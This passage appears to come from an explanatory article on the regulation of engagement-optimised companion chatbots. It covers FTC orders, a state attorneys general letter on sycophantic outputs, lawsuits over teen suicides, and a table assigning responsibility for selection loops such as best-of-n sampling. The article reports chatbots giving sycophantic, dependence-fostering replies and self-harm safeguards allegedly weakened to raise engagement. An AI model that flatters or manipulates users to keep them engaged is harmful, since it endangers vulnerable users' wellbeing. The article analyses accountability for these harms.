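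An earlier version of the bill came closer to regulating selection loops. It would have required operators to prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more engagement. Lawmakers removed that requirement before the bill passed. An app like Chai can therefore obey the law's rules on disclosure and suicide and still select every reply to keep users coming back.

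The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't need an AI-specific law to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from users' engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm. These are the right questions to ask about a deployment loop. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, and such a study doesn't by itself establish that anyone broke the law.

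That December, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chai, about sycophantic and delusional outputs. They asked the companies to separate decisions about model safety from the pursuit of revenue, to make named executives responsible for such outputs, and to allow independent audits. They also warned that existing state laws might apply, though the letter itself created no new duties.

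Separating the decisions would have helped in April 2025, when OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update but OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval. It would help less with best-of-n sampling, where software selects the output. There, the safety team would need control over the filter, the number of drafts or the scorer.

Lawsuits have tested whether a chatbot's design can be defective. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the app's characters, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component, which suggests that a model's supplier can sometimes be held responsible along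 with the company that runs the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial decided whether the design was defective.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that the company had designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence, and later added that it had weakened self-harm safeguards to increase engagement. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Raine had broken its terms of use. The engagement claim depends on why OpenAI made particular design choices, which internal test results could help to establish.

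A California law that took effect in 2026 also bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. A deployer therefore couldn't escape liability just because its scorer had picked the harmful reply without human involvement. The injured person would still have to prove the rest of the case, including that the reply caused the harm.

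### Responsibility for each loop

| Loop | Who can measure the harm | Who can stop it | Main rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-n sampling | The deployer, by comparing selected and unselected drafts; sometimes the provider, from follow-up requests | The deployer, by switching off the scorer; a provider that hosts the model, by ending access | Consumer law on misleading claims; usage policies; Article 5 if manipulation risks significant harm |
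| A/B test | The deployer, if it measures more than engagement | The deployer, by rejecting the winner | Consumer law; product liability for injuries; SB 243's disclosure and suicide rules for companion chatbots |
| Bandit | The deployer, by reviewing the options and tracking complaints | The deployer, by removing an option | Consumer law on advertising; Article 5 in serious cases |
| Automatic prompt optimisation | The deployer; a provider that hosts the model can also test the prompts | The deployer, by restoring an old prompt; the provider, by training the model to refuse harmful instructions | Usage policies and model specifications; Article 25 if the change substantially modifies a high-risk system |
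| Training on winners | Whoever trains the model and can compare it with the original | Whoever controls the weights | Product liability for injuries; the AI Act's duties for model providers if the training uses more than about a third of the original compute |
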